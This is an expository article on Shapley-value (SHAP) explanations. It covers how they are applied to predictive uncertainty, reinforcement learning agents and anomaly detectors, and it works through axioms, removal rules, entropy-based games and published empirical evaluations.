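# Shapley-value explanations of uncertainty, reinforcement learning agents and anomaly scores

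## Shapley values and the new quantities to be explained

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a number among the parties that jointly produced it. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as part of cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can achieve together. Machine learning researchers later adopted it to explain models, treating the input features (such as the columns of a table) as the players and, usually, a single prediction as the number to divide. If a lender's model puts one applicant's risk of default at 30 per cent and the average applicant's at 10 per cent, the Shapley values divide the difference of 20 percentage points among income, age, past arrears and the model's other inputs. SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is the family of methods and software that does this.

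People want explanations of other numbers besides predictions. A doctor may ask why a model is unsure about this patient when it was sure about the last one. An engineer may ask which sensor readings led a learning controller to open a valve, or which ones set off an alarm. To address these questions, researchers now also use Shapley values to divide up measures of uncertainty, action probabilities or expected rewards, and anomaly scores.

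### The formula and its axioms

A game has a set N of n players and a payoff function v, which gives every subset of the players a number. Such a subset is a coalition. When player i joins a coalition S, the payoff changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which is i's marginal contribution to S. The Shapley value of i is a weighted average of these contributions over all coalitions that leave i out:

φ_i = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

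*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) interprets the weights as probabilities. Suppose the players arrive one at a time in random order. The weight on S is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i, so the Shapley value is the average amount i adds on arrival.

A small example comes from Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*. A parliament has 100 members: 49 from party A, 49 from party B and 2 from party C. A bill needs a simple majority. Let the payoff be 1 if a coalition can pass the bill and 0 if it can't, so that any two parties earn 1 and any single party earns 0. Party A can join four coalitions:

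- Joining nobody has weight 1/3 and adds 0.
- Joining B has weight 1/6 and adds 1.
- Joining C has weight 1/6 and adds 1.
- Joining B and C has weight 1/3 and adds 0, because those two already have a majority.

The sum is 1/3. The same arithmetic gives 1/3 each for B and C, so the party with two seats has as much power as each party with 49.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the values to add up to v(N) − v(∅), the full group's payoff minus the empty group's. Symmetry requires equal values for two players who make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them. Linearity requires that if one game's payoffs are a weighted sum of two other games' payoffs, each player's value is the same weighted sum of their values in those two games. The null-player axiom requires a value of zero for a player who changes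 no coalition's payoff.

The proof starts with a simple game for each group T, which assigns 1 to coalitions containing all of T and 0 to the rest. Players outside T change nothing, so they get zero. Members of T are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give them 1/|T| each. Every payoff function with v(∅) = 0 is a unique weighted sum of these games, so linearity fixes all the values. The vote in parliament is the sum of the games for AB, AC and BC, minus twice the game for ABC. Party A's value is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/3, which is 1/3 again.

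The null-player axiom does not follow from efficiency, symmetry and linearity, although Beechey and colleagues describe it as a consequence of them. Splitting the total equally among all players satisfies those three axioms but gives a share to players who contribute nothing. The null-player axiom matters because it appears to guarantee that a feature the model ignores gets no credit, but whether it does depends on how one turns the model into a game.

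### How a prediction becomes a game

A model requires a complete input, but a payoff function must return a number when only some of the features are present. The survey *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) starts from this mismatch. Features in the coalition keep their values from the case under study. For the others, the analyst must choose a removal rule, which sets what replaces them.

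One option is a fixed baseline, such as zero. For f(x1, x2) = x1 · x2 at the point (1, 1), the baseline (0, 0) gives each feature an attribution of 1/2, because changing either one alone leaves the output at 0. With the baseline (1, 0), the first feature already has its final value, so the second gets the full attribution of 1. Each result is correct for its baseline, but often nothing in the problem favours one baseline over another. Most methods therefore average over many replacement values drawn from data. There are two common ways to draw them, described here using x_S for the known values and X_R for the random values of the remaining features.

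Unconditional sampling: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

Conditional sampling: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

Suppose a person's height is known to be two metres and their weight is missing. Unconditional sampling draws the weight from everyone in the dataset, while conditional sampling draws it only from people who are two metres tall. Unconditional sampling is also called "marginal" or "interventional", and conditional sampling is also called "observational" or "on-manifold". The two rules are equivalent if the features are independent. Otherwise, they can give different payoffs and attributions.

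Both the conditional and unconditional versions are called SHAP. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, defined SHAP values with the conditional expectation. Because that is hard to compute, they approximated it by assuming independent features, which amounts to unconditional sampling. Usage is still unsettled. In February 2026, *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* described the unconditional version as dominant, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* described the conditional version as standard.

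The cleanest illustration of the difference is due to Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. Let f(x1, x2) = x1, so that the model ignores the second feature altogether. Let both features be binary and always equal, each being 0 half the time and 1 half the time. At the input (1, 1) the payoffs and attributions are:

| | Conditional sampling | Unconditional sampling |
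| --- | --- | --- |
| Payoff with no feature known | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Payoff with x1 known | 1 | 1 |
| Payoff with x2 known | 1 | 1/2 |
| Payoff with both known | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution to x1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Attribution to x2 | 1/4 | 0 |

The difference comes from the third row. Under conditional sampling, knowing that x2 = 1 reveals that x1 = 1, so the expected output rises to 1 and x2 gets half the credit. In general, x2's attribution is x1/2 − 1/4. Unconditional sampling never credits a feature the model doesn't use, because fixing that feature doesn't change the average output.

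This is consistent with the null-player axiom, which applies to the game rather than to f. Although f ignores x2, x2 changes a payoff in the conditional game and so is not a null player there. The effect also occurs outside toy examples. Chen and colleagues report a mortality model that had no access to body mass index, yet conditional sampling gave the index high importance because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure. The drawback of unconditional sampling is that it evaluates the model at inputs, such as (1, 0), that never occur. Researchers still disagree about which rule is preferable.

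Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the payoff of all 2ⁿ coalitions of n features, over a million for 20 features, so software uses shortcuts. KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, works for any model. It evaluates a sample of coalitions and fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients estimate the Shapley values. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg, Erion and colleagues presented in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), uses the branching structure of decision trees to avoid listing the coalitions. DeepSHAP passes differences from a set of reference inputs backwards through a neural network to get quick but biased estimates of the unconditional values.

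TreeSHAP has two versions. One computes the unconditional values exactly for a given set of background data, and the other approximates the conditional values from the share of training cases that went down each branch. The 2019 software used the approximate conditional version by default. Recent releases default to unconditional sampling, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). Two studies that report "TreeSHAP values" may therefore have computed different quantities.

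### Uncertainty as the payoff

The payoff in the Shapley formula need not be a prediction. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) shows that explaining only the prediction can miss a feature that affects uncertainty. Let X and Z be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let the outcome Y follow a normal distribution with mean X and standard deviation Z. The best prediction of Y is X, so X receives all the credit and Z none. But Z determines how far the outcome is likely to fall from the prediction. About 95 per cent of outcomes land within 0.1 of the prediction when Z is 0.05, and within about 1.8 when Z is 0.9.

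One remedy is to use the variance as the payoff. The variance here is Z², which averages 1/3 over all cases. For a case with Z = 0.9, the variance is 0.81, and if missing features are averaged out, the Shapley values attribute the entire excess of 0.48 over the average to Z.

Variance suits numerical outcomes, but the usual measure for categories is entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, where the sum runs over the possible classes and the natural logarithm gives the result in nats. If a model gives two diagnoses 50 per cent each, the entropy is 0.69. It falls to 0.33 at 90 and 10 per cent, and to 0 at complete certainty. Entropy is also defined for continuous outcomes, where it can be negative. For a normal distribution it equals ½ ln(2πeσ²), so it depends only on the logarithm of the variance σ². For normal distributions, variance and entropy would therefore rank cases in the same order but could still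 divide the credit between features differently.

It often matters where uncertainty comes from. Aleatoric uncertainty is due to noise in the data: two patients with identical records may have different outcomes, and no quantity of further records of the same kind will change that. Epistemic uncertainty is due to the model's limited knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Watson and colleagues separate the two with an ensemble, a collection of models that each give a probability for every class:

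- Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged probabilities.
- Aleatoric uncertainty is the average of the members' own entropies.
- Epistemic uncertainty is the total minus the aleatoric part.

Suppose every member of an ensemble predicts that a patient has a 50 per cent chance of having a disease. The total uncertainty is 0.69 nats, all of it aleatoric, because the members agree. Now suppose half of them predict 99 per cent and the other half 1 per cent. The average is still 50 per cent and the total still 0.69, but each member's prediction is nearly certain, so the aleatoric part is only 0.06 and the epistemic part 0.64 (figures are rounded). Variance splits similarly, with the average of the members' predicted variances as the aleatoric part and the variance of their predicted means as the epistemic part.

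The ensemble measures disagreement among its members. If they all learned the same error from the same data, the estimate of epistemic uncertainty will be close to zero where it should be high, and an attribution of that estimate will have the same fault.

Explaining a model's uncertainty is a different task from measuring how uncertain an explanation is, though papers on the two use nearly the same words. If f is the prediction and h its uncertainty, explaining the uncertainty means finding the attributions φ_i(h). Measuring how uncertain an explanation is means finding how much φ_i(f) would vary if, for instance, training had gone slightly differently.

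In *UbiQTree*, Dubey, Anžel and colleagues (2025) measure the uncertainty of SHAP values themselves. They trained a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, on intensive-care records to predict whether a hospital stay would be short, medium or long. They then drew many differently weighted subsets of the trees, computed SHAP values for each subset and measured the spread. The features with the largest attributions, such as the number of transfers within the hospital, were also the least stable, and the correlation between importance and instability ran from 0.69 for long stays to 0.89 for medium ones. This is partly because large attributions have more room to vary than small ones, but size doesn't explain why some attributions changed sign between subsets. The results help readers judge how far to trust an explanation of the predicted length of stay, but they don't explain why the model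 is less certain about one patient than another.

### Actions, returns and value functions

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward. At each step the agent observes a state, which is a list of features such as a vehicle's speed and position, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward. The agent's policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state.

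The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, with later ones discounted:

G_t = R_(t+1) + γ R_(t+2) + γ² R_(t+3) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step contributes 8.1 to the return. The value function gives the expected return from each state if the agent follows its policy from there. A related function gives the expected return after a particular action in a given state. Agents rarely have access to the true value function, and many learn an estimate of it during training.

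An analyst can therefore choose to explain the probability of an action, the expected return, or somebody's estimate of that return. Removing a feature affects each differently. An agent that can't observe a feature may act differently from then on and collect a different return. If only the person estimating the return lacks the feature, the agent acts as before and only the estimate changes. Beechey and colleagues call the three quantities behaviour, outcomes and predictions, and argue that earlier work often didn't make clear which one it was explaining.

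### Anomaly scores

An anomaly detector learns what normal data look like and gives each new case a higher score the less normal it looks. There is usually no label to check the score against, and an operator who receives an alarm needs to know where to look. Four kinds of score recur in the literature.

The negative log-likelihood is −ln p(x), where p is a probability model of normal data, so rare cases score high. Reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and rebuilds it. After training on normal data, the network rebuilds similar cases well and unusual ones badly. The score is the squared difference between the input and its reconstruction. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data on random features at random thresholds until every point is isolated. Unusual points take few splits to isolate, so a low average number of splits gives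 a high score.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the mean μ, with the features' variances and correlations (the matrix Σ) taken into account:

d(x) = √[ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ]

If two sensors each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9, the readings (1, 1) have a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.0 from the mean and the readings (1, −1) have a distance of about 4.5. The values 1 and −1 are each only one standard deviation from the mean, but the pair is abnormal because the sensors normally move together. For normally distributed data, the negative log-likelihood is half the squared distance plus a constant, so the two scores rank cases in the same order.

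The example shows why Shapley values appeal to people who work on anomalies. They provide a rule for dividing up a score that no feature produced alone. An even split between the sensors is fair by the axioms, but if only one sensor is broken, a repair crew would want a different answer.

Researchers take broadly four views on how to handle these new payoffs. Some apply standard SHAP to the new score as if it were any other model output. Others redesign the game so that a coalition's payoff reflects what the score means when some features are missing. A third group would divide the score among the causal mechanisms that generated the data, and a fourth would use something other than Shapley values. They disagree about what should replace a missing feature, whether the attributions point to the true cause in cases where it is known, and whether anyone can compute them at scale and make better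 decisions with them.

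## The view that standard SHAP can be applied to any score

The simplest view is that the new payoffs need no new method. Shapley's four axioms govern how to divide a payoff, whatever it measures, so an analyst who accepts them for a predicted house price has no obvious reason to reject them for the variance of that price.

Linearity is especially useful here because many of the new scores are sums or differences. For example, the width of a prediction interval is its upper end minus its lower end. If a machine's age has an attribution of 40 minutes for the upper end of a predicted repair time and 10 minutes for the lower end, its attribution for the width is 30 minutes. This requires the analyst to use the same removal rule for both ends. Similarly, a feature's attributions for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty add up to its attribution for the total.

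Reusing standard SHAP is also convenient because an analyst can run KernelSHAP on a detector or agent already in service, without retraining it or accessing its internals. For tree ensembles, TreeSHAP is also fast. The same software explains predictions, so an analyst can directly compare the explanation of a prediction with the explanation of its uncertainty.

The quality of the results has to be tested empirically, and the published checks vary a great deal in strength. Many researchers check whether the attributions make sense to someone who knows the field. This can expose an absurd model, but an explanation may be plausible and still misdescribe the model, or may look strange because it correctly describes a strange model. A more convincing check compares the attributions with something known in advance, such as noise that the researcher added through chosen features.

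### Dropout variance and interval width

Dropout switches off random units of a neural network during training. Monte Carlo dropout also does this after training. The analyst runs the same input through the network many times and treats the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty explanation of artificial intelligence models by SHAP*, applied SHAP to this measure for three models, one predicting house prices, one classifying remote-sensing images and one classifying electrocardiograms. They found that feature values that are rare in the training data lead to greater uncertainty.

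Cheng and colleagues argue that this supports the explanations because it agrees with common sense. One would hope to see it, since a model has little training data on rare values. But a method that flagged rare values without using the model would pass the same check.

An advantage of prediction intervals is that their width is in units people use. For *Quantifying and Explaining Machine Learning Uncertainty in Predictive Process Monitoring*, Mehdiyev, Majlatow and Fettke (2023) worked with a German manufacturer of vessel components whose planners relied on experience to guess how long each production step would take. The firm's log covers 30 activities with very different durations. Plasma welding took nearly three and a half hours on one order, while an X-ray examination was logged at nine seconds.

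Mehdiyev and colleagues trained a quantile regression forest on this log. An ordinary random forest predicts an average of the training outcomes that fall in the same leaves as the new case. A quantile forest keeps the whole distribution of those outcomes, so it can also return percentiles such as the 5th and 95th. The researchers then used SHAP to explain the prediction interval instead of the predicted duration, for single cases and for whole activities. A planner can use this to see which specifications of an order make its duration hard to predict. The planner can't check the answer against the log, because nobody knows the true spread of durations for a given set of specifications, or which specification widened it.

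A local explanation also needs a score that varies from case to case. Conformal prediction uses a model's errors on held-out data to build intervals that cover a chosen share of outcomes. Some versions add the same margin to every prediction, so the interval width never changes. When explaining that width, standard SHAP would give every feature an attribution of zero. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) uses the width and each endpoint of conformal intervals as payoffs. For one of the interval methods it covers, the width attributions are the same for every new case. They may describe the model in general, but they don't explain why one case is harder to predict than another.

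The best evidence for reusing standard SHAP comes from an experiment with known sources of noise. In *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Iversen, Witzke and colleagues (2025) gave a neural network a second output for the variance of the outcome and ran KernelSHAP on that output. In their artificial dataset, 70 features determined the average outcome and five others determined how noisy it was. SHAP identified all five noise features when applied to the variance, but did not detect them when applied to the predicted mean.

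They also added five noise features to each of three real datasets. For individual cases, SHAP recovered between 85 and 93 per cent of these features on average. It did worse on artificial data with a more complicated noise pattern, where it recovered 70 per cent of the noise features and gave them only 44 per cent of the total attribution. It still beat two more elaborate methods in most settings.

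The claim that reuse requires no retraining isn't quite true, because a network that predicts only a mean needs the extra output and a round of fine-tuning. All the features in the artificial data were independent, so the experiment doesn't show how well SHAP works when features are correlated.

Iversen and colleagues also ran a check without added noise features. They disturbed the three features that each method ranked as most important and measured whether the variance estimates became worse at tracking the model's actual errors. On a dataset of 1,599 red wines, this made almost no difference for any method. They attribute this to the small dataset, which made the uncertainty hard to learn.

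### Autoencoders

Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, used unmodified KernelSHAP but chose their payoff with some care. They explain one reconstructed feature at a time instead of the total anomaly score. Their example is a prescription for a large amount of painkillers, written for a 30-year-old man with no other illnesses who was recently in a car accident. The method has four steps:

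1. Calculate the reconstruction error of each feature and rank the features by it. Suppose the amount of the drug has a scaled value of 1 but the autoencoder reconstructs it as 0.01, which puts it near the top.
2. Keep the worst-reconstructed features until they account for a chosen share of the total error. For the display they gave to users, the researchers chose 80 per cent.
3. For each of these features, run KernelSHAP with its reconstructed value as the payoff and the other features as the players. Replacements for missing features come from a background set of 200 records.
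4. Separate the features that push the reconstruction away from the true value from those that push it towards the true value. Here the man's age, his good health and a previous prescription only five days earlier all lower the reconstructed amount, so they contribute to the anomaly. The accident raises it and so offsets the anomaly.

An investigator therefore learns that the amount is unusual specifically for a healthy young man who obtained painkillers five days ago, and that the accident may be an innocent reason for it.

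Antwarg and colleagues also ran KernelSHAP directly on the total reconstruction error. In most cases, the features with the highest SHAP values were those with the largest reconstruction errors. The researchers found this reassuring, but it also suggests that SHAP on the total adds little to the list of errors that the autoencoder already provides. That list can also mislead, as Takeishi and Kawahara (2020) point out in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, because a normal feature may have a large reconstruction error when a feature it usually moves with is abnormal. The four-step method starts from the same list, although its later steps may recover the abnormal feature.

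To check their method against a known answer, Antwarg and colleagues built autoencoders by hand for data in which x5 = x1 + x2 and x6 = x3 + x4. They then created 5,000 anomalies by giving x5 or x6 a random value. The explanations contained the expected features in all but seven cases, and a larger background set corrected those seven. They also tested data with 22 binary features, two of which were logical combinations of others. This time the autoencoder learned the relationships through training, and the explanations matched expectations every time.

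When the researchers altered x5, they counted an explanation as correct if it contained x1, x2 and x5, because the sum connects those features. The experiment is therefore good evidence that SHAP recovers the relationships an autoencoder relies on, but not that it can single out x5 as the altered value.

Two tests on credit-card and network-intrusion data gave mixed results. In one, the researchers replaced the values of a randomly chosen feature with noise, trained an autoencoder and checked how high that feature ranked in the explanations. It ranked lower with SHAP than with LIME, an older method that fits a simple model around a single case.

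In the other test, they took 400 anomalies from each dataset, replaced the features at the top of each explanation with more normal values and measured the change in the anomaly score. The table gives the average scores (lower is better):

| | Credit cards, replaced by means | Credit cards, replaced by reconstructions | Intrusions, replaced by means | Intrusions, replaced by reconstructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
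| Before any change | 0.0252 | 0.0252 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Features chosen with SHAP | 0.0173 | 0.0173 | 0.0006 | 0.0003 |
| Features chosen with LIME | 0.0189 | 0.0187 | 0.0023 | 0.0004 |
| Features chosen at random | 0.0181 | 0.0182 | 0.0017 | 0.0004 |

SHAP does best in every column, but on the credit-card data a random choice of features achieves about 90 per cent of SHAP's reduction in the anomaly score. On the intrusion data, replacing SHAP's features with their means makes the records slightly more anomalous, likely because an average value can clash with the rest of the record. Unconditional sampling carries the same risk. The paper nevertheless reports that SHAP significantly reduced the score on both datasets with either kind of replacement.

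Specialists at a car manufacturer also tried the method, using its explanations to review 114 suspicious warranty claims that an autoencoder had picked from 15,000 claims with 1,000 features each. Four of them said in interviews that the explanations showed them where to start looking and helped most with complicated claims. The researchers didn't compare the specialists' decisions with decisions made without the explanations, so the trial doesn't show whether the explanations improved them.

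Takeishi and Kawahara call the evaluations in this and two other early studies of Shapley values for anomalies mostly qualitative. That is a little harsh on Antwarg and colleagues, who measured a lot, though not whether their method finds the faulty feature.

### Isolation forests

TreeSHAP suits isolation forests because it can attribute a point's path length in each tree (the number of splits needed to isolate it) to the point's features. Shapley values are linear, so these attributions can be averaged over the forest. If a typical point takes ten splits to isolate and the point being explained takes six, the attributions add up to −4. The feature with the most negative attribution did the most to isolate the point. *Why Are You Weird?* (2021) uses the same idea, that a feature matters if it shortens the path, but measures the shortening directly, without Shapley values.

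The anomaly score that users see is usually 2^(−h/c), where h is the average path length and c is a constant that depends on the sample size, rather than the path length itself. The score and the path length rank cases identically, but their attributions may rank the features of a single case differently because the score isn't a linear function of the path length. Analysts should therefore report whether the attributions add up to the score or to the path length.

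Some researchers use a second model alongside the anomaly detector. *Extending Decision Predicate Graphs for Comprehensive Explanation of Isolation Forest* (2025) describes a system by Liu and Aldrich for coal data that combines an isolation forest, a random forest and SHAP. If SHAP explains the random forest in such a system, the explanation is only as good as how well the random forest approximates the detector. Running TreeSHAP on the isolation forest avoids this problem.

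An exact TreeSHAP calculation may still not be helpful, however. *Evaluating Tree Explanation Methods for Anomaly Reasoning* (Sharma, Mirzan and colleagues, 2020) compared TreeSHAP with TreeInterpreter for explaining anomalous running times of cloud-computing jobs. TreeInterpreter is a simpler method that follows a case down each tree and credits each change in the prediction to the feature used at that split. Unlike TreeInterpreter, SHAP guarantees consistency, meaning that a feature's attribution can't fall if the model changes to depend more on that feature. SHAP took longer to compute, and this guarantee did not necessarily lead to better explanations. The study concerns tree-based models in general, but it weakens the argument that good axioms are enough to recommend a method.

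### Trained agents

A trained policy is also a function from features to numbers, so SHAP applies to it directly. Rizzo, Vantini and Chawla (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Explainability for Traffic Signal Control*, used real traffic data to train an agent to control the lights at a roundabout. The agent chose among 11 phases, each a different combination of green and red lights. They compared its choices with the traffic and checked that it responded to the road detectors. They then used SHAP to estimate how each detector affected the choice of phase, and concluded that the explanations were meaningful given the traffic volumes and lane occupancy. They judged the explanations by whether they were plausible, though the separate check of the agent's responses gives their conclusion some support.

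Schreiber, Ramos and Bazzan (2021), in *Towards Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, applied SHAP to an agent trained with deep Q-learning. The agent's network outputs an estimated return for each action, so SHAP divides up these estimates rather than action probabilities. Beechey and colleagues object that attributions of an estimated return don't explain how well the agent actually performs. Schreiber and colleagues report that their approach improved travel time by about 21 per cent, but this result doesn't show whether the explanations are accurate.

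The same approach soon spread to other kinds of control. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control* (Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering, 2021) used SHAP on an agent that controls a vehicle's speed. *Explainable AI in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Emergency Control* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) followed up a 2020 paper that had applied SHAP to agents for emergency control of power grids. Explanations could matter a great deal to a grid operator, who may have to decide quickly whether to trust an agent's action.

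An example from electricity trading shows that standard SHAP is easy to use but that its output may mean little. ASSUME is a software framework for simulating electricity markets. In its *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Tutorial*, an agent sets two prices for a large nuclear plant: one for the minimum output the plant must produce and one for the additional output it can vary. The agent observes 38 features, including forecasts of demand and prices for the next 12 hours. Its bids raise the market price from less than €50 to nearly €100 per megawatt-hour for the first nine hours of the day.

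The explanation takes only a few lines of code. KernelSHAP uses 85 per cent of the states logged during training as its background and explains the agent's bids in the other 15 per cent. The log includes early episodes in which the agent acted at random, so the baseline is an average bid partly over situations the trained agent might never encounter.

The most important feature for both bids is the price forecast for seven hours ahead. A higher forecast raises the bid for the minimum output and lowers the bid for the rest. ASSUME offers an economic reason for this but labels it speculation, and notes that all the SHAP values are very small because the agent had trained for only 15 episodes. After longer training, the forecast for the next hour becomes important instead. It would have been easy to explain the importance of the seven-hour forecast convincingly, even though the agent had barely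 learned anything.

Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) give a more careful example in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*. Their agent controls industrial air compressors, and its reward penalises energy costs, excess pressure and switching compressors on and off too often. Besides running SHAP, they calculated how much a small change in each input would alter the agent's action. They also tested the agent on situations they had constructed, such as different pressures combined with rising forecasts of demand, and checked whether its responses made physical sense.

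System pressure and the demand forecasts influenced the agent's decisions most, and the state of individual compressors mattered less. An engineer would expect this from the reward, and the hand-made situations provide evidence about the agent that doesn't depend on SHAP. The agent also used about 4 per cent less energy than the installed controller, which is evidence that the agent works well but not that the explanations are correct. Bezold and colleagues had no correct attributions to compare theirs with. They would have needed an agent whose decision rule they knew in advance, as Antwarg and colleagues knew the wiring of the autoencoders they built by hand.

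## Games designed for predictive uncertainty

When standard SHAP explains an uncertainty score, it computes the score for complete inputs and then averages over possible values of the missing features. Suppose a model gives a diagnosis with certainty once it has a blood test result, whether positive or negative. The uncertainty is zero for every complete record, so the average is also zero and the test gets no credit. Yet a doctor who hasn't seen the result may be very unsure of the diagnosis. Some researchers have therefore redesigned the game so that a coalition's payoff is the uncertainty that remains when only its features are known.

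### Four payoffs based on entropy

Watson and colleagues compare several payoffs, which are easiest to understand through the surprise of an outcome, −ln p(y | x_S). Here p(y | x_S) is the probability of outcome y for someone who knows only the features in S, so unlikely outcomes have a high surprise. An earlier method, LossSHAP, can divide up the surprise of the outcome that actually occurred, but this requires the analyst to know that outcome. The following payoffs avoid the problem by averaging over possible outcomes:

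- Cross-entropy is the average surprise when outcomes occur with their probabilities given the complete input, p(y | x). The payoff is minus this average, so it rises as the coalition's predictions improve.
- KL divergence is the cross-entropy minus the entropy of p(y | x). It is zero if the coalition gives the same probabilities as the complete input, and positive otherwise. The payoff is again the negative.
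- Local conditional entropy, H(Y | x_S), is the average surprise when outcomes occur with the probabilities p(y | x_S). It is the uncertainty of someone who knows only the coalition.
- Expected entropy is the entropy given a complete input, averaged over the missing features.

The cross-entropy and KL payoffs differ only by the entropy of p(y | x), which is the same for every coalition. This entropy cancels out of every marginal contribution, so the two games give identical attributions.

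An example with a single feature shows how the games differ, because that feature then receives the whole total. Let X be 1 in 80 per cent of cases and 0 in the rest. The outcome Y is 1 with probability 0.75 if X = 1 and with probability 0.5 if X = 0, which makes 0.7 overall. The totals in nats are:

| Payoff | What the attributions add up to | Case with X = 0 | Case with X = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
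| KL divergence or cross-entropy | Divergence between the outcome's probabilities given x and its overall probabilities | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Local conditional entropy | Entropy given x, minus entropy with nothing known | 0.082 | −0.049 |
| Expected entropy | Entropy given x, minus the average of that entropy over all cases | 0.105 | −0.026 |

Learning that X = 0 makes the outcome harder to predict, and learning that X = 1 makes it easier. Both entropy payoffs change sign between the two cases. The KL total is never negative, because it measures how far the features move the probabilities, whether towards certainty or away from it. An entropy payoff is therefore the better choice for an analyst who wants to know why a model is unsure.

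The entropy payoffs also have different baselines. The baseline for local entropy is knowing none of the case's features. Its attributions average −0.022 over all cases, and the average is negative because X tends to reduce uncertainty about Y. The baseline for expected entropy is other cases whose features are all known, so its attributions average zero.

### Zero contributions and conditional independence

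Watson and colleagues prove that, for three of these payoffs (KL divergence, cross-entropy and local entropy), adding a feature X_j to a feature set S leaves the payoff unchanged in every possible case if and only if Y is conditionally independent of X_j given the features in S. Conditional independence means that X_j provides no further information about Y once the features in S are known.

If X_j adds no information about Y given X_S, then p(y | x_S, x_j) equals p(y | x_S), and adding X_j can't change the payoff. To prove the converse, Watson and colleagues average the contribution of X_j over all cases. Apart from its sign, this average is the conditional mutual information between Y and X_j given X_S, which is zero only under conditional independence. So if the contribution is zero in every case, X_j must be uninformative. Standard SHAP for predictions has no such guarantee, because a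 feature that affects only the variance of Y contributes nothing to the expected value.

The link is slightly weaker for a single case. Let X and Z be binary and let Y be the larger of the two. If Z = 1, then Y = 1 whatever X is, so X contributes nothing to the coalition {Z}, although it matters when Z = 0. A zero contribution in one case usually means that the feature is uninformative there, but there are exceptions. Suppose X and Z are fair coin flips and Y is 1 with probability 0.3 + 0.4X − 0.2Z. When both equal 1, learning X alone moves the probability of Y = 1 from 0.4 to 0.6. These values are equally far from 0.5, the true probability given both features, so the contribution in the KL game is zero even though X changed the prediction. Such exact coincidences have probability zero if the distribution is drawn at random from a continuous range, but Watson and colleagues warn that near-coincidences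 may be common in finite samples.

The theorem is about a feature's contribution to one coalition. A Shapley value averages contributions over many coalitions, and positive and negative contributions can cancel, so a feature with a Shapley value of zero may still be informative. Watson and colleagues concede that this averaging makes the interpretation less clear.

The theorem also doesn't cover expected entropy. Let X1 and X2 be fair coin flips. If X1 = 0, Y equals X2, and if X1 = 1, Y is a new coin flip. Y is independent of X1, since it equals 1 with probability 0.5 for either value of X1. But the entropy of Y given both features is 0 when X1 = 0 and 0.69 when X1 = 1, so learning that X1 = 1 raises the expected entropy from 0.35 to 0.69, and X1 makes a contribution. The reverse can also happen, as Watson and colleagues' normal-distribution example shows.

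### The normal example, with two payoffs

In that example, Y has mean X and standard deviation Z, where X and Z are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Given both features, the entropy of Y is ½ ln(2πeZ²), or about 1.42 + ln Z. Because ln Z averages −1 over the interval, the expected entropy is 0.42 with no feature known, compared with 1.31 when Z = 0.9. Z receives the whole difference, 1 + ln 0.9 ≈ 0.895 nats. X receives an attribution of zero because the entropy given both features doesn't depend on X, even though X determines the mean of Y.

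Local entropy has no simple formula here, because Y is no longer normal when a feature is missing. Variance illustrates the same point and is easy to calculate. The table compares the variance of Y given only the known features with the score that standard SHAP would use, Z² averaged over the missing features:

| | Variance of Y given the known features | Average of Z² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither feature known | 0.417 | 0.333 |
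| X known | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Z known | 0.893 | 0.810 |
| Both known | 0.810 | 0.810 |
| Attribution to Z | 0.477 | 0.477 |
| Attribution to X | −0.083 | 0 |

Someone who doesn't know X is uncertain about both the noise around the mean and where the mean is. A uniform variable between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, or 0.083. Learning X reduces the variance by this amount, whatever value X takes and whether or not Z is known, so its attribution is −0.083.

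The variance of Y given the known features equals the average variance over the possible complete inputs plus the variance of the prediction across those inputs. Standard SHAP applied to a variance score keeps only the first term. Watson and colleagues prove the equivalent result for entropy, that local entropy exceeds expected entropy by the information that the missing features carry about Y.

The right game depends on the decision. A doctor choosing which test to order should care about what each result would reveal, so local entropy or the variance given the known features is more suitable. If every patient's record is complete and the doctor wants to know why this patient is harder to diagnose than most, expected entropy gives the more relevant comparison.

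### What the experiments use

Local entropy takes a lot of computation because it requires the distribution of Y given every possible coalition, and training a separate model for each is impractical with many features. Expected entropy requires only one function, h(x), which estimates the uncertainty for a complete input.

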